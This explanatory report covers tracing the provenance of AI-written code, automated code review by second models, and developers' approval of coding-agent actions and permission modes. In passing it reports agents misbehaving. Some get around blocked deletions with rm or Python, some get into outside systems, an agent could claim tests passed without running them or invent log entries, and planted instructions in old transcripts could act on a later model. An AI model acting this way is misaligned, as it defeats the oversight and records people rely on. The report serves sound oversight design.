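In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers of AI-written code cared much more than usual about where the code came from and who took responsibility for it. Neither the finished code nor a recording of the running program contains that information, so a tool has to save it during the work.

Information about the origin of code is called its *provenance*. Someone looking at a line may want to know four things about it:

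- who or what wrote it
- what instruction they were following
- what checks it went through
- who accepted it

Programmers already have a command that helps with authorship. `git blame` prints, beside each line of a file, the commit that last changed the line, with its author and date. For the edited tax line in the invented shop, it might print this:

```
7c1e9d2 (J. Berg 2026-09-14 15)     return round_cents(sum(item.tax for item in items))
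```

The agent committed under the name of Berg, the developer who gave it the job, so the `git blame` output looks just as it would if Berg had typed the line. *Agent Trace* (2026), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, notes that blame can't show whether a change came from a person, an AI or both. Blame also doesn't show the instruction, checks or approval behind a change, except for what the commit message mentions.

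This mattered less when people wrote the code, because a colleague could ask Berg about it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) argues that review and audit assume an author who can answer questions later, whereas nobody is left to ask once an agent's session ends. In the opinions that Agarwal and colleagues collected, programmers complained that they had to work out what AI-written code was for before they could check it.

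### Agent Trace

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (January 2026) proposes a common format for provenance records that any coding tool can read and write. Each record must have a version number, an ID, a timestamp and a list of files. Within each file, the record groups ranges of lines by the conversation that produced them. The contributor for a range can be `human`, `ai`, `mixed` (a person edited AI code, or the reverse) or `unknown`. A record can also include the name of the model that wrote the AI code, the commit, a link to the conversation, and a *content hash*, a short value computed from the text of the range.

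Here is a simplified record for the tax edit:

```
revision:      7c1e9d2
file:          shared/tax.py
lines:         15 to 15
contributor:   ai, with the model's name
conversation:  link to conversation 318
content hash:  murmur3:4be07c15
```

Suppose a customer complains that an invoice for three items shows 1.01 in tax, when their own books show 1.02. A developer repeats the order and traces the amount to line 15 of `shared/tax.py`. The specification then gives three steps:

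1. Run blame on line 15, which returns revision 7c1e9d2.
2. Find the trace record for that revision and file.
3. Find the range that contains line 15, which belongs to conversation 318.

The link opens the conversation, where Berg's prompt was "Add discount codes to the checkout" and Berg never mentioned rounding. The developer now knows that nobody at the shop decided to change the rule, so restoring the old one won't undo a colleague's decision. With blame alone, they would have had to ask Berg, who may never have noticed the line.

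The lookup only works from a line that somebody suspects. If the customer had complained about the refund instead, the developer would probably have started in the refund code. The agent never changed that code, so the lookup would lead to whoever wrote it years ago. Deleted code has no line to look up. Reformatting can also hide who wrote a line, because blame returns the last commit to change it, even if that commit only changed the spacing. *Between the Commits* (2026) notes that SZZ, a research method that traces bugs through blame, is known to have this flaw.

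Content hashes help when code moves, because the text keeps the same hash in its new place. But each hash covers a whole range of lines, 26 in the specification's example. If a developer renames one variable in that range, the hash no longer matches for any of the 26 lines.

Most of the useful fields are optional. The shortest valid record in the specification shows that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, but not the commit, model or conversation. The format has no standard field for test results or for the person who approved the change, though vendors can add their own. The `human` label does not include the person's name.

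Cursor deliberately designed the format not to assess code quality, track legal ownership, or record what data trained the model. It also lets each tool decide where to store the records and what to do when developers rewrite a project's history. In November the specification was still at version 0.1.0, and its examples don't fit the schema, which accepts version numbers like 1.0 but not 0.1.0. One developer, in a note also called *Agent Trace* (2026), looked forward to a standard but couldn't see how to use the sample code.

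### Keeping the records attached

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, stores its records next to the code. Each time an agent edits a file or runs a command, the extension compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. It counts edits made between the agent's turns as human. When the developer commits, it saves the result as a *git note*, a piece of text attached to a commit but stored separately, so the commit itself doesn't change. A note for the shop might begin like this:

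```
checkout/discounts.py
  session_1 1-212
shared/tax.py
  session_1 15
```

Below the list, the note gives the agent, the model, the human author and a link to the full session.

A note belongs to one commit ID. Developers often *rebase* their work, which replays commits on top of newer code, or *squash* several commits into one. Both operations create commits with new IDs, but the notes stay attached to the old ones. Git AI therefore detects these operations and moves the notes to the new commits, although its documentation lists known gaps, including files renamed with `git mv`.

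Git AI's *Changelog* lists many ways records have gone missing. Copilot, Codex and Cursor each introduced new names for their editing tools, and Git AI silently stopped tracking edits made with those tools until it recognized the new names. In repositories with around a thousand commits an hour, some users' notes never reached the server because too many people were writing at once. Squashes and rebases lost some notes and attached others to the wrong commits. Git AI reports fixes for all of these, but agents change so often that similar problems will probably recur.

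When a tool misses an agent's edit, it may label the lines as human. Git AI had to correct this for lines that fell between two AI edits. A reader who sees that label could wrongly assume that a colleague had thought the lines through carefully. Tools should label lines with a missing record as `unknown`, a label that Agent Trace already has.

Another tool, *agentdiff*, gives each record its own ID, so the record survives a squash. But the record's line numbers still refer to the old commit, so a tool has to work out where those lines went.

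Designers must also decide how much of the conversation to link to each line. A whole session may cover several unrelated tasks, but a single prompt may be only "go ahead". *Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa et al., 2026) describes a tool that links each line to the prompt that changed the code and the planning prompts before it. With Claude Code and Codex, the tool includes at most five planning prompts, so the record of a longer discussion omits the beginning, where the developer often explained what they wanted.

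Tracybot shows the full text because a summary leaves out the options that the developer and agent rejected. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that, in practice, AI-written summaries of session logs obscured some of the agent's decisions. *Lore* (2026) proposes recording decisions in the commit message instead, which anyone can read without extra tools. However, the message contains only what its writer thought worth mentioning.

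### What a signature proves

Anyone with access to an ordinary file can edit it, so a company that needs records for an audit or a dispute may want them signed. To sign a record, a tool computes a signature from the record's contents and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the record has changed.

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a signed record format in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The record contains the messages, the commands the agent ran, their output and, where the provider reveals it, the model's reasoning. It can also include line ranges much like those in Agent Trace, though Birkholz et al. note that this part is untested on real sessions.

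| Question | `git blame` | Agent Trace | Signed conversation record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what wrote the line? | Author of the last commit to change it | Human, AI, mixed or unknown | The same, if it includes line ranges |
| Under which instruction? | No | Optional link to the conversation | The conversation itself |
| With which checks? | No | No standard field | Commands and output from the session |
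| Who accepted it? | No | No standard field | No standard field |

According to Birkholz and colleagues, a valid signature shows that the claimed signer produced the record, but not that the contents are true. Nobody can detect changes made before signing. An agent that controls its own recording can leave out or invent entries, which is why the format identifies the recording tool separately from the agent. The signer also supplies the times in the record. Anyone who steals the key can forge records that look genuine.

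A signer who regrets a record could also claim that somebody stole the key. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (draft, May 2026) proposes registering signed records with an independent log, so that nobody can later deny that a record existed.

A signature on conversation 318 could help the shop settle a dispute with a contractor over whether the shop had asked for the new rounding, because it would prove that nobody had edited the prompt since the signing. But the signature would still be valid if the agent had written "All tests pass" without running any tests.

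### Whether a record can replace reading

Good records make it much faster to trace a fault and correct it, so a team that keeps them might argue that it no longer needs to read changes first. If the shop learned that one model tended to change where rounding happens, it could list every line that model wrote and check those lines first. *TraceCoder* (2026) links each revision of a piece of code to the failed test that led to it, so a developer who wants to change the code has a test to rerun.

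But a recall can begin only after somebody notices a fault. The shop's refund error costs a cent at a time, and no provenance record would draw attention to it. A record also does not show which rounding rule is right. The record for line 15 would have the same model, prompt and line number even if the shop did want to round on the total.

A record may still help someone who does read the change. A careful reader who sees a line about rounding under a prompt about discount codes might ask why it is there. In regulated work, the record can also show who must not review the change. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* describes software under NQA-1, a nuclear quality standard that requires verification by someone other than the originator. The paper treats the person directing the agent as the originator, however much of the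 code the agent wrote, so somebody else has to check it.

Git AI also promotes using these records to measure how much AI-written code survives in production, as a sign of the code's reliability. This has the same weakness as the revert rate, because code with an unnoticed fault also survives. The tax edit would count as durable until the customer complained. Git AI is now part of OpenAI, which sells one of the agents that customers would be comparing.

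### Secrets, surveillance and labels

Developers sometimes paste passwords into prompts, and an agent's database query may return customers' details. If a tool stores the conversation in Git, this data ends up in every copy of the project that includes the records and is very hard to delete. Git AI therefore scans and redacts sessions and keeps them outside Git.

Other developers may then be unable to open the conversation that a record links to. According to the README of Git AI's *git-ai*, an individual user's transcripts stay on that person's computer. If Berg had worked this way, the developer investigating the invoice would learn which model wrote line 15 but couldn't open the conversation. On Git AI's team platform, only the person who created a raw transcript can read it, according to its changelog. That protects Berg's privacy, but the developer would still have to ask Berg.

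Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least twelve months, but acknowledge that this may conflict with privacy rules about deleting personal data. They also warn that malicious instructions in an old conversation may take effect if another model later processes the record. With Git AI's `/ask` command, for example, an agent reads the original transcript to explain why the code is the way it is. The tool should treat everything in the transcript as material to quote and never follow instructions it finds there.

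Some developers who evaluated Tracybot worried that companies would use the records to monitor them. Their worry is plausible, because Git AI's dashboards show team leads usage patterns and live activity.

Labelling who or what wrote the code may also affect how people judge it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly labelled the author of each piece as junior or senior, and as having used AI or not. The seniority label biased the ratings, but the AI label didn't. This agrees with the experiment on 385 developers that Rahman and colleagues cite, though reviewers may react differently where AI use is still unusual.

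In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers spent longer on code labelled as AI-written but scrutinized it about as closely as other code. The AI label therefore seems fairly harmless. Showing that a senior engineer prompted the agent could be riskier, so a review tool could hide the engineer's job title until the reviewer has given a verdict.

### Disclosure rules and actual use

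Many open-source projects rely on contributors to report their use of AI. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found that 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects had a policy on AI contributions. Of those, 60 (51%) required disclosure, or 6% of all the projects. The true share may be slightly lower, because the 60 include Electron, whose policy only encourages disclosure.

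The terminal program Ghostty has one of the strictest rules on AI use. Contributors must name the tool and describe how much it helped, and they must be able to explain the code without its help. Other projects ask for disclosure only when AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part, but don't define those words. The database project ClickHouse doesn't require disclosure, because it regards AI as "a normal developer's tool, similar to an IDE, an OS, or a keyboard".

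Disclosure of AI use appears to be rare even where projects ask for it. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked at eight mainstream scientific Python projects, all of which request disclosure. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests from 2026 included one. Among eleven quantum-computing projects, only three of which request disclosure, the median was 0.43%. These figures are a lower bound on AI use, and one contributor can skew a project's figure. In one project, half of the year's commits disclosed AI use, and a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

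Some coding agents add a line to a commit that names them as co-author. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no such line in 23,065 commits by students on a prototyping course. AI use was visible only where the students had mentioned it in prose.

When people don't disclose which agent wrote their code, software can sometimes guess. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five agents. The classifier identified which agent had sent each one with an F1 score of 97.2%, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and misses. The researchers haven't yet validated it on pull requests that people submit with agent-written code in them, where a project would most need it. Identifying the agent also doesn't reveal the prompt.

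Automatic recording avoids relying on contributors' honesty or memory, and several companies have backed it. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the format's supporters. In April, Thoughtworks reported early interest from teams but rated the format only "Assess". NDTV Profit's *Taking On Microsoft’s GitHub?* reports that Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, which may make the format's neutrality harder to maintain. OpenAI is also buying Pierre, a maker of code-storage tools. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Acquires Pierre Computer Company to Boost Its Codex Platform*, OpenAI wants to connect the code companies release with the decisions their teams made.

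There is little direct evidence that developers use these records. In interviews for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), programmers wanted to see which lines came from AI but disagreed about whether the prompt history would change how they reviewed code. Albu and colleagues report that some reviewers in the eye-tracking study used the prompt to guide their review. In their own survey, 21 of 24 participants rated Tracybot's grouping of prompts at least four out of six for how clearly it represented a developer's intent. But the participants saw only screenshots, and 19 of them had at most two years of professional experience.

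*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists provenance among the kinds of evidence whose effect on review still needs testing. Albu and colleagues suggest an experiment measuring how well developers understand agent-written changes when they review them with and without Tracybot. If some of the changes contained planted faults, as in the seniority study, the experiment could also measure whether the records help developers find those faults.

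## Review by a second model

Most teams have no equivalent of the nuclear standard's rule that somebody else must check the work, and many now leave at least some of the checking to a model. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents to a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells automated review and benefits if customers worry about agents that check themselves, sponsored the survey of 377 people. Even so, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code.

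### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer is usually a coding agent set up to review code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in a fairly typical setup. The reviewer received the pull request's title and description, the diff, and a copy of the whole project with its history up to that point. It worked in a loop, spending 75% of its steps reading and searching files and only 8% running code. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the ten, took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 per review.

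The reviewer finishes by listing its findings, with the most severe first. Much of the filtering happens before it writes the list, because the standard instructions are to report only important findings. A tool can filter again by showing only the top few.

The harm from a reviewing model's mistake depends on the model's permissions. If it can only comment, a mistake wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. If it can block a merge, a mistake holds up a good change, and if it can approve one, a mistake may let through a fault that no person has looked for.

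A reviewer that can edit the code may also break it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solve 116 programming-contest problems and then review both sets of solutions. The reviewer returned a final program but couldn't run anything. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests:

| Author | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
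|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13 that had worked. Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke five, but the result was still no better than Claude's unreviewed work, which cost about half as much. A reviewer that can run tests would presumably do less damage. A tool that lets the reviewer edit should run the tests before and after each edit and discard any edit that makes a passing test fail.

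### When author and reviewer miss the same faults

Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and the reviewer catches 80% of the faults. Then 1% of all changes are faulty and get through:

```
5% × 20% = 1%
```

Now suppose the reviewer shares the author's assumptions and is blind to half of the faults. It still catches 80% of the others:

```
5% × (50% + 50% × 20%) = 3%
```

Three times as many faults escape. Adding more reviewers that miss the same faults hardly helps, because even a hundred of them can't bring the escape rate below 2.5%.

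Two reviewers' errors are *independent* if one missing a fault doesn't change the chance that the other misses it. Their miss rates then multiply, so if each misses 20% of faults, only 4% get past both. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author and a reviewer from the same model family are close to this case, because they share training data and training goals. Without a specification, the reviewer can also only check whether the code is consistent with itself.

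The writing and reviewing models might both make the mistake in the shop's tax edit. An agent that tends to round on the total when writing code will probably accept that rounding when reviewing it.

### A new session, another model or other instructions

The 50% blindness figure above is invented, and there is no good measurement of the real one. The most direct attempt is *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces (ten of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed the pieces in new sessions, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

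One Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Together they found 85, or 56.7%. If their results had been independent, they would have found about 96, so the two models tended to miss the same errors despite coming from different companies.

Two Claude reviews together found 64 errors (42.7%), the same number as a single GPT-5.4 review. The mixed pair may therefore have found more errors than the two Claude reviews mainly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews came within about four percentage points of the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

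Starting a new session made little difference. Claude's F1 score was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the piece, and the difference was again not significant. A second review in the same conversation scored lower, at 21.7%. Withholding the original request from the other models changed their scores by at most three points.

The experiment is small, its texts are all in Korean, and a program matched findings to errors. Song also couldn't check Claude's review records against the model's raw output. Three separate rounds of Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the size of any gain is very uncertain.

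A reviewer whose errors are independent of another model's can still make many errors. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) found almost no correlation between the errors of two models that checked code repairs (0.02, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.27), but at the same level of coverage, one model's error rate was 4% and the other's was 24%.

Yang and colleagues tried similar variations on real bugs, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the basic reviewer. The percentages are the share of known bugs that appeared in its top five comments:

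| Arrangement | Bugs that people caught before merging | Bugs that people caught later | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| One review, told to be more comprehensive | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |
| Three reviews by the same model, combined | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Three reviews by different models, combined | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |

In this test, a mix of models did no better than three runs of one model. Changing the instructions worked better than either, at a quarter of the cost. But the new instructions barely helped Claude Opus 5, which already reported more findings by default. The changes under review date back to 2015, so people must have written many of them. The test therefore can't measure blind spots that a reviewer shares with an AI author. For now, a team with money for one extra review should probably choose the strongest reviewer it can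 get and worry less about which company made it.

### How many faults reviewers find

The bugs in that table come from CRBugBench, a set of 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. Each task is a real pull request containing a bug that somebody later confirmed and fixed. Claude Opus 5's top five comments identified the bug 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released in February.

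Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from a large company's private code. One reason is that only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. The shop's refund error is also not visible in the diff.

The models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Some reviewers relied on the author's description of the code. In one task from the Selenium project, every model endorsed a faulty condition because the code comment and the pull request description both described the intended behavior.

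Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. But half the bugs are in the benchmark because a human reviewer caught them, so the figure partly reflects how the researchers built the benchmark. It also contains no bugs that nobody has noticed. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, whose Copilot software ran the reviews.

Detection rates were far lower on another benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). Even the strongest agents detected about a third of its 584 known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. The two benchmarks use different bugs and different sets of reviewers, so a team can't take either rate as an estimate for its own code.

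False alarms are harder to count, because a comment that matches no known bug may still be right. They can outnumber correct flags when most changes are good. If 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, a reviewer that catches 80% of them flags 40. If it also flags 10% of the 950 good changes, it raises 95 false alarms, and only about 30% of its flags are correct. In Song's experiment, about 27% to 35% of the findings from reviewers in new sessions matched a planted error. Some of the other findings may have been real errors that weren't planted.

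### Agents' comments on GitHub

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied how developers respond to such comments. They collected 278,790 review conversations, each attached to particular lines of code, from 300 open-source projects from 2022 to November 2025.

Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code suggestions that agents made and 56.5% of the 25,673 that people made. That is around 14,500 adopted suggestions from each group, but developers had over three times as many suggestions from agents to go through.

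The researchers examined 383 of the agents' suggestions to find out why developers had rejected them. Of these, 28.7% were wrong and 16.4% were unnecessary. For another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the suggestion was useful even though it counts as a failure in these figures.

Adopted suggestions from agents added an average of 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for those from people. The agents' suggestions also made the code slightly more complex, while people's suggestions made it slightly simpler. These effects are tiny per suggestion but could add up across thousands.

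People and agents also made different kinds of comments. In over 95% of their comments, agents proposed improvements or pointed out defects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as questions about why the author had removed something. A question like that might have exposed the new rounding rule.

When people reviewed agent-written code, the reviews took 11.8% more rounds of conversation than reviews of human-written code. Some of the extra discussion was wasted, as when an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then wrote that it couldn't.

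The data provide little evidence about agents reviewing agents, because there were only 928 such conversations, and in 94% of them an agent was reviewing its own code. The study ends in November 2025, before most of the models tested on CRBugBench came out. It also counts comments from a person's account as human, even if a model wrote them.

### What reviewers at Microsoft report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers how AI is changing code review. They interviewed 24, most of whom had heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August. The paper doesn't name the developers' company, but it is evidently Microsoft, where all four researchers worked at the time.

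Of those asked, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because automated review dealt with the small errors. Others had little choice because they could no longer read everything. Fifty-six percent said they now spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem.

Automated review was nearly universal there. 93% had seen a review bot comment on a pull request, and 82% had themselves used AI for reviewing. Most thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder, and 22% said easier.

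The researchers tested four measures of how much people used automated review or saw its comments. None was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty. Developers with too much to review have the most reason to adopt these tools, and one interviewee had built a review agent for that reason, so the results don't show that the tools are useless. But they are evidence against expecting an automated reviewer alone to solve a company's review backlog.

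The most common complaint was that AI comments missed important issues, which 54% said happened at least half the time. Nearly as many (53%) said the comments were too long or complex that often, and 46% worried that they had relied on AI and reviewed too little themselves.

Respondents also picked the two most helpful strategies that didn't depend on AI review:

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Among their top two |
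|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready, with a passing build, before review | 41% | 15% |

Survey respondents' favourite strategy for AI review was to run it before any colleague looks at the change, followed by using several passes or several agents on one pull request. In CRBugBench, extra reviews brought only small gains for their cost. The survey measured what people found helpful, which may differ from what catches faults, and only 9% of those invited responded.

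Reviewers who rated ways to manage their own attention gave the highest ratings to being selective within a pull request and setting aside more time, with little difference between the two. A model's comments can make that selection worse. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew experts' attention to the places the reviews mentioned. The experts found more minor issues but not more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

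### What the reader should see

Those results favour a short list. Opus 5 named the known bug in its first comment 42% of the time, in its first three 63% of the time, in its first five 72% and in its first ten 77%. A tool could show the first three to five comments and collapse the rest. *CR-Bench* (2026) warns that hiding comments risks hiding a critical defect, so the reader should be able to open the collapsed ones. The order of the comments seems more useful than their severity labels. In Song's experiment, reviewing models made by a different company from the model that wrote the code labelled 70% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms.

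Each comment about a fault should come with a way to reproduce it. For the shop, it might look like this:

```
shared/tax.py, line 15: refunds can exceed the tax paid
Try:     buy three items taxed at 0.335, return them one at a time
Before:  charged 1.02, refunded 1.02
Now:     charged 1.01, refunded 1.02
```

The tool can run those steps on both versions before it shows the comment. The owner can then see that the fault is real without reading code or trusting the model. This would also remove many false alarms and push reviewers to execute code more than 8% of the time. Some real problems, such as a confusing design, have no steps to run, so the tool should keep comments about them but label them as unconfirmed.

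The review should also state plainly what it didn't cover:

```
Not opened:   refunds/, 6 of the 38 changed files
Not run:      payment service, database update
No rule for:  whether to round tax per item or per order
```

The tool can produce the first two lines from its log of which files the reviewer opened and what it ran, so the reviewer can't leave anything out. The last line depends on the reviewer's judgement, and a reviewer that makes the same assumption as the author will leave it out. A team can help by giving the reviewer the team's written business rules, and perhaps by withholding the author's description until the reviewer has read the code once.

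Even a complete log wouldn't justify a green tick labelled "reviewed", because reviewers opened the faulty file in nearly every CRBugBench task and still missed over two-fifths of the bugs. If a review finds nothing, the tool should display "no faults found" above the list of what the reviewer didn't check, and keep this result separate from approval.

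## Approving an agent's actions and undoing its changes

A person using a coding agent accepts its code and also approves its actions, such as running a command, reading a file or connecting to a website. These actions can do harm that no diff shows. Suppose the shop's agent, while testing discount codes, runs a clean-up script that also deletes the database table of past refunds. The table isn't one of the project's files, so the diff doesn't show the deletion. The diff also wouldn't show the agent reading the shop's payment password. In several incidents in 2026, agents got into outside organisations' systems, and reading the agents' code wouldn't have revealed it.

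### A survey of 203 developers

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked whether developers who read code carefully are as careful about an agent's actions. They recruited current users of coding agents in August and September through social media and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies.

The researchers kept 203 of 583 survey submissions. They first removed 122, mostly because they were incomplete, duplicated or failed an attention check. They then removed 251, all from the social media channel, that were completed in under 13 minutes, compared with a median of 24 minutes in a pilot. They excluded seven more by hand, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". Of the remaining respondents, 64% lived in the United States and half used agents daily.

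When reviewing agent-written code, 63% of respondents compared it with the requirements and 56% inspected the diff. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). Most respondents (69%) agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

Survey respondents then reported how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share giving those answers for a single type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

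About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. So how carefully developers review code doesn't reliably predict how carefully they review an agent's actions.

Respondents also rated how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without examining them in 48 of the 77 pairings of an activity with an action type, though the correlations were weak to moderate (0.16 to 0.43). They didn't use more safeguards to compensate. The link between autonomy and unexamined approvals may be partly circular, since approving an action without examining it is a way of granting autonomy.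 But autonomy in documentation and research showed no such link, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the questions about autonomy and approvals measured different things.

Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

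People who inspected diffs were an exception, as they less often approved four types of action without examining them: reading secrets, accessing private data, changing production settings and running destructive commands. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Only six of the 76 pairings of a review practice with an action type were significant, and in one of those six, developers who consulted documentation were more likely to approve reading secrets without a close look. I'd therefore treat the result for diffs as a hypothesis to test.

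The researchers asked respondents in an open question what would make them give agents more autonomy. More reliable work came up in 66% of the 175 usable answers. The researchers sorted the other requests into three groups: agents that are observable (35%), agents bounded by permissions and other limits (34%) and agents whose actions are reversible (19%). At least one of these three came up in 59% of the answers. One respondent wanted it to be "difficult for the agent to create a large, silent failure".

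These results are self-reported, and nobody observed the approvals. Approving a familiar, harmless command without a close look can be sensible, so the 61% doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes. The survey also didn't ask which actions people had approved in advance through their settings. The 203 respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, and the time cutoff may have excluded some honest people who answer quickly, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

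### Why people stop reading prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most prompts are for safe commands, so approving is nearly always right, and each uneventful approval gives users a reason to read the next prompt less carefully. A plan, by contrast, appears once and concerns something the developer has an opinion on.

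In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Anthropic also reports a direct test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been people who approve prompts quickly anyway, in which case fatigue explains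 only part of the drop. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with a model, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Even a developer who reads approval prompts carefully can miss a harmful action, because a prompt usually shows a command and not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

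### Limits set in advance

If people decide badly when a prompt interrupts them, they might decide better beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second group had a model review actions for them, and a third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

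Standing rules cut prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who were asked to approve every action. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared, and then they usually said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Developers may choose differently, but a tool shouldn't count an "ask" rule as a limit.

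Instructions alone don't limit what an agent can do. Anthropic explains in Claude Code's documentation that the program enforces permission rules, while text in a prompt or in `CLAUDE.md`, a project's instruction file, only influences what the model tries to do. Many written instructions can't be turned into enforceable rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) gives the example "never commit secrets", which permission rules can't enforce because they don't inspect what a file contains. Rules that match the text of commands are also easy to get around. In the reports that Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied, agents whose tools had blocked a deletion used `rm` or Python's delete function instead.

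### How current tools decide what to allow

Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out:

| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing, and common file commands such as moving and copying |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that a second model approves, where available |
| Auto | Everything, with checks by a second model |
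| Don't ask | Only tools the user has approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Everything (for isolated machines only) |

"Don't ask" is among the strictest of the six modes and "bypass permissions" is the loosest, though their names are easy to confuse. A user's "deny" rules apply in all six. No mode automatically approves certain actions, such as using `rm` to delete a folder the tool lists as critical.

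In August, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in it on every plan. Auto mode applies the user's rules first, but ignores any "allow" rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code. A second model then checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks one, the agent tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to prompting the user for approval. The second model is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

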